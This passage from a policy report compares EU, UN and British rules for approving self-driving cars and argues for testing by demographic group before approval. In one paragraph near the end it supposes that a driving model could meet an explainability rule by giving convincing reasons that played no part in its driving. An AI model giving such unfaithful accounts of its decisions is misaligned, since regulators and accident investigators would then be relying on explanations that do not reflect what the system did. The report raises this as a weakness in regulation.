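The link is also limited to AI systems that are "safety components". Under EU machinery law, a safety component is something the machine could run without, such as an emergency stop. Nearly every safety-relevant component in a self-driving car is also needed for driving, so that definition would exclude most of them. The AI Act's own definition is broader and includes any component whose failure endangers people. Fernández Llorca and colleagues still want a clear statement of which AI systems in a car count as safety components.

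A law amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the later date applies to products in Section A. Carmakers therefore don't have to start testing their cars by demographic group on either date. The Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision covers listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so it doesn't help a pedestrian either.

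### The United Nations regulation

A UN body adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, though any of them can decline to apply it. A companion technical regulation is for countries with other systems, such as the United States.

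GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the companion text, which requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, results from simulation, track and road tests, a safety case, and monitoring once the cars are in use. A June 2026 proposal added a duty to document the limitations of each simulation tool. The general standard is that the cars must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the rules do not set a single performance figure.

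The summary mentions neither tests by demographic group nor explanations of individual decisions. A summary may omit details, but if the rules do not require group tests, each company will decide whether to include them in its safety case. An approval authority could still ask for them by questioning whether the evidence covers children or wheelchair users.

### Britain's draft safety principles

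Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes ten principles. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the full framework is expected by late 2027.

This is the only one of the three regimes with an explicit principle on fairness between road users. Principle 6 is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principle 7 is that the vehicles should be considerate around people at greater risk, including children, older adults and disabled people. Principle 6 would be hard to judge without testing by group, so the draft encourages such testing, but it doesn't require any particular test.

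The meaning of "disproportionate" matters a great deal. Suppose human drivers would hit ten people on foot and ten wheelchair users in a million encounters with each group, while a self-driving fleet would hit one person on foot and eight wheelchair users. The fleet complies because it raises neither group's risk, even though it is eight times as likely to hit a wheelchair user as a person on foot.

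If the fleet hit eleven wheelchair users instead, their risk would be 10% higher, and officials would have to decide whether that was disproportionate. A report for the European Commission, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), sets a stricter standard. As Fernández Llorca and colleagues summarise it, deploying the cars would be unethical if the risk to any group rose at all, even if overall risk fell.

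The government considered a principle on explainability but decided it would fit better in other parts of the framework. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. One reason was that early British fleets will be too small for anyone to tell with statistical confidence whether they have met it.

### Whether approval should require group tests and explanations

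That reason for rejecting a numerical target is also a good argument for testing by group before approval. If a fleet is too small to measure its overall collision rate, it is far too small to measure the rate for wheelchair users, so without other tests an official would have almost no evidence for judging Principle 6. A tester can stage 300 crossings by a dummy in a wheelchair, on a track or in a validated simulator. If the car never hits the dummy, the rule of three puts the collision rate below about 1%.

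A manufacturer could argue that collisions are what matter, and that a detector's miss rate predicts them poorly. This is a good reason to test the whole car instead of the detector alone, but it doesn't show that the car is equally safe for everyone.

The amount of testing required is a more serious objection. Testing six groups in five kinds of weather, with 300 runs for each combination, would take 9,000 runs. Regulators could reduce the work by starting with groups for which they already have reason to expect trouble, such as children, and by doing most runs in simulation. They should set a minimum performance for every group instead of limiting the gap between groups.

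The case for requiring explanations is weaker. A paper from the University of York quotes advice from Britain's National Physical Laboratory that automated decisions "must be explainable" and that cars should store key data from before, during and after an accident. An official can check the log for the stored data, but has no accepted test for whether a decision is explainable. A driving model's written reasons can be plausible without affecting its path, so a model could satisfy a rule requiring convincing explanations by giving reasons that played no part in its driving.

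The laboratory also advised that investigators should be able to examine a system after an incident. A regulator could make this possible by requiring companies to keep the sensor data and the exact software version, so that investigators can run matched-input tests on the recorded scene.
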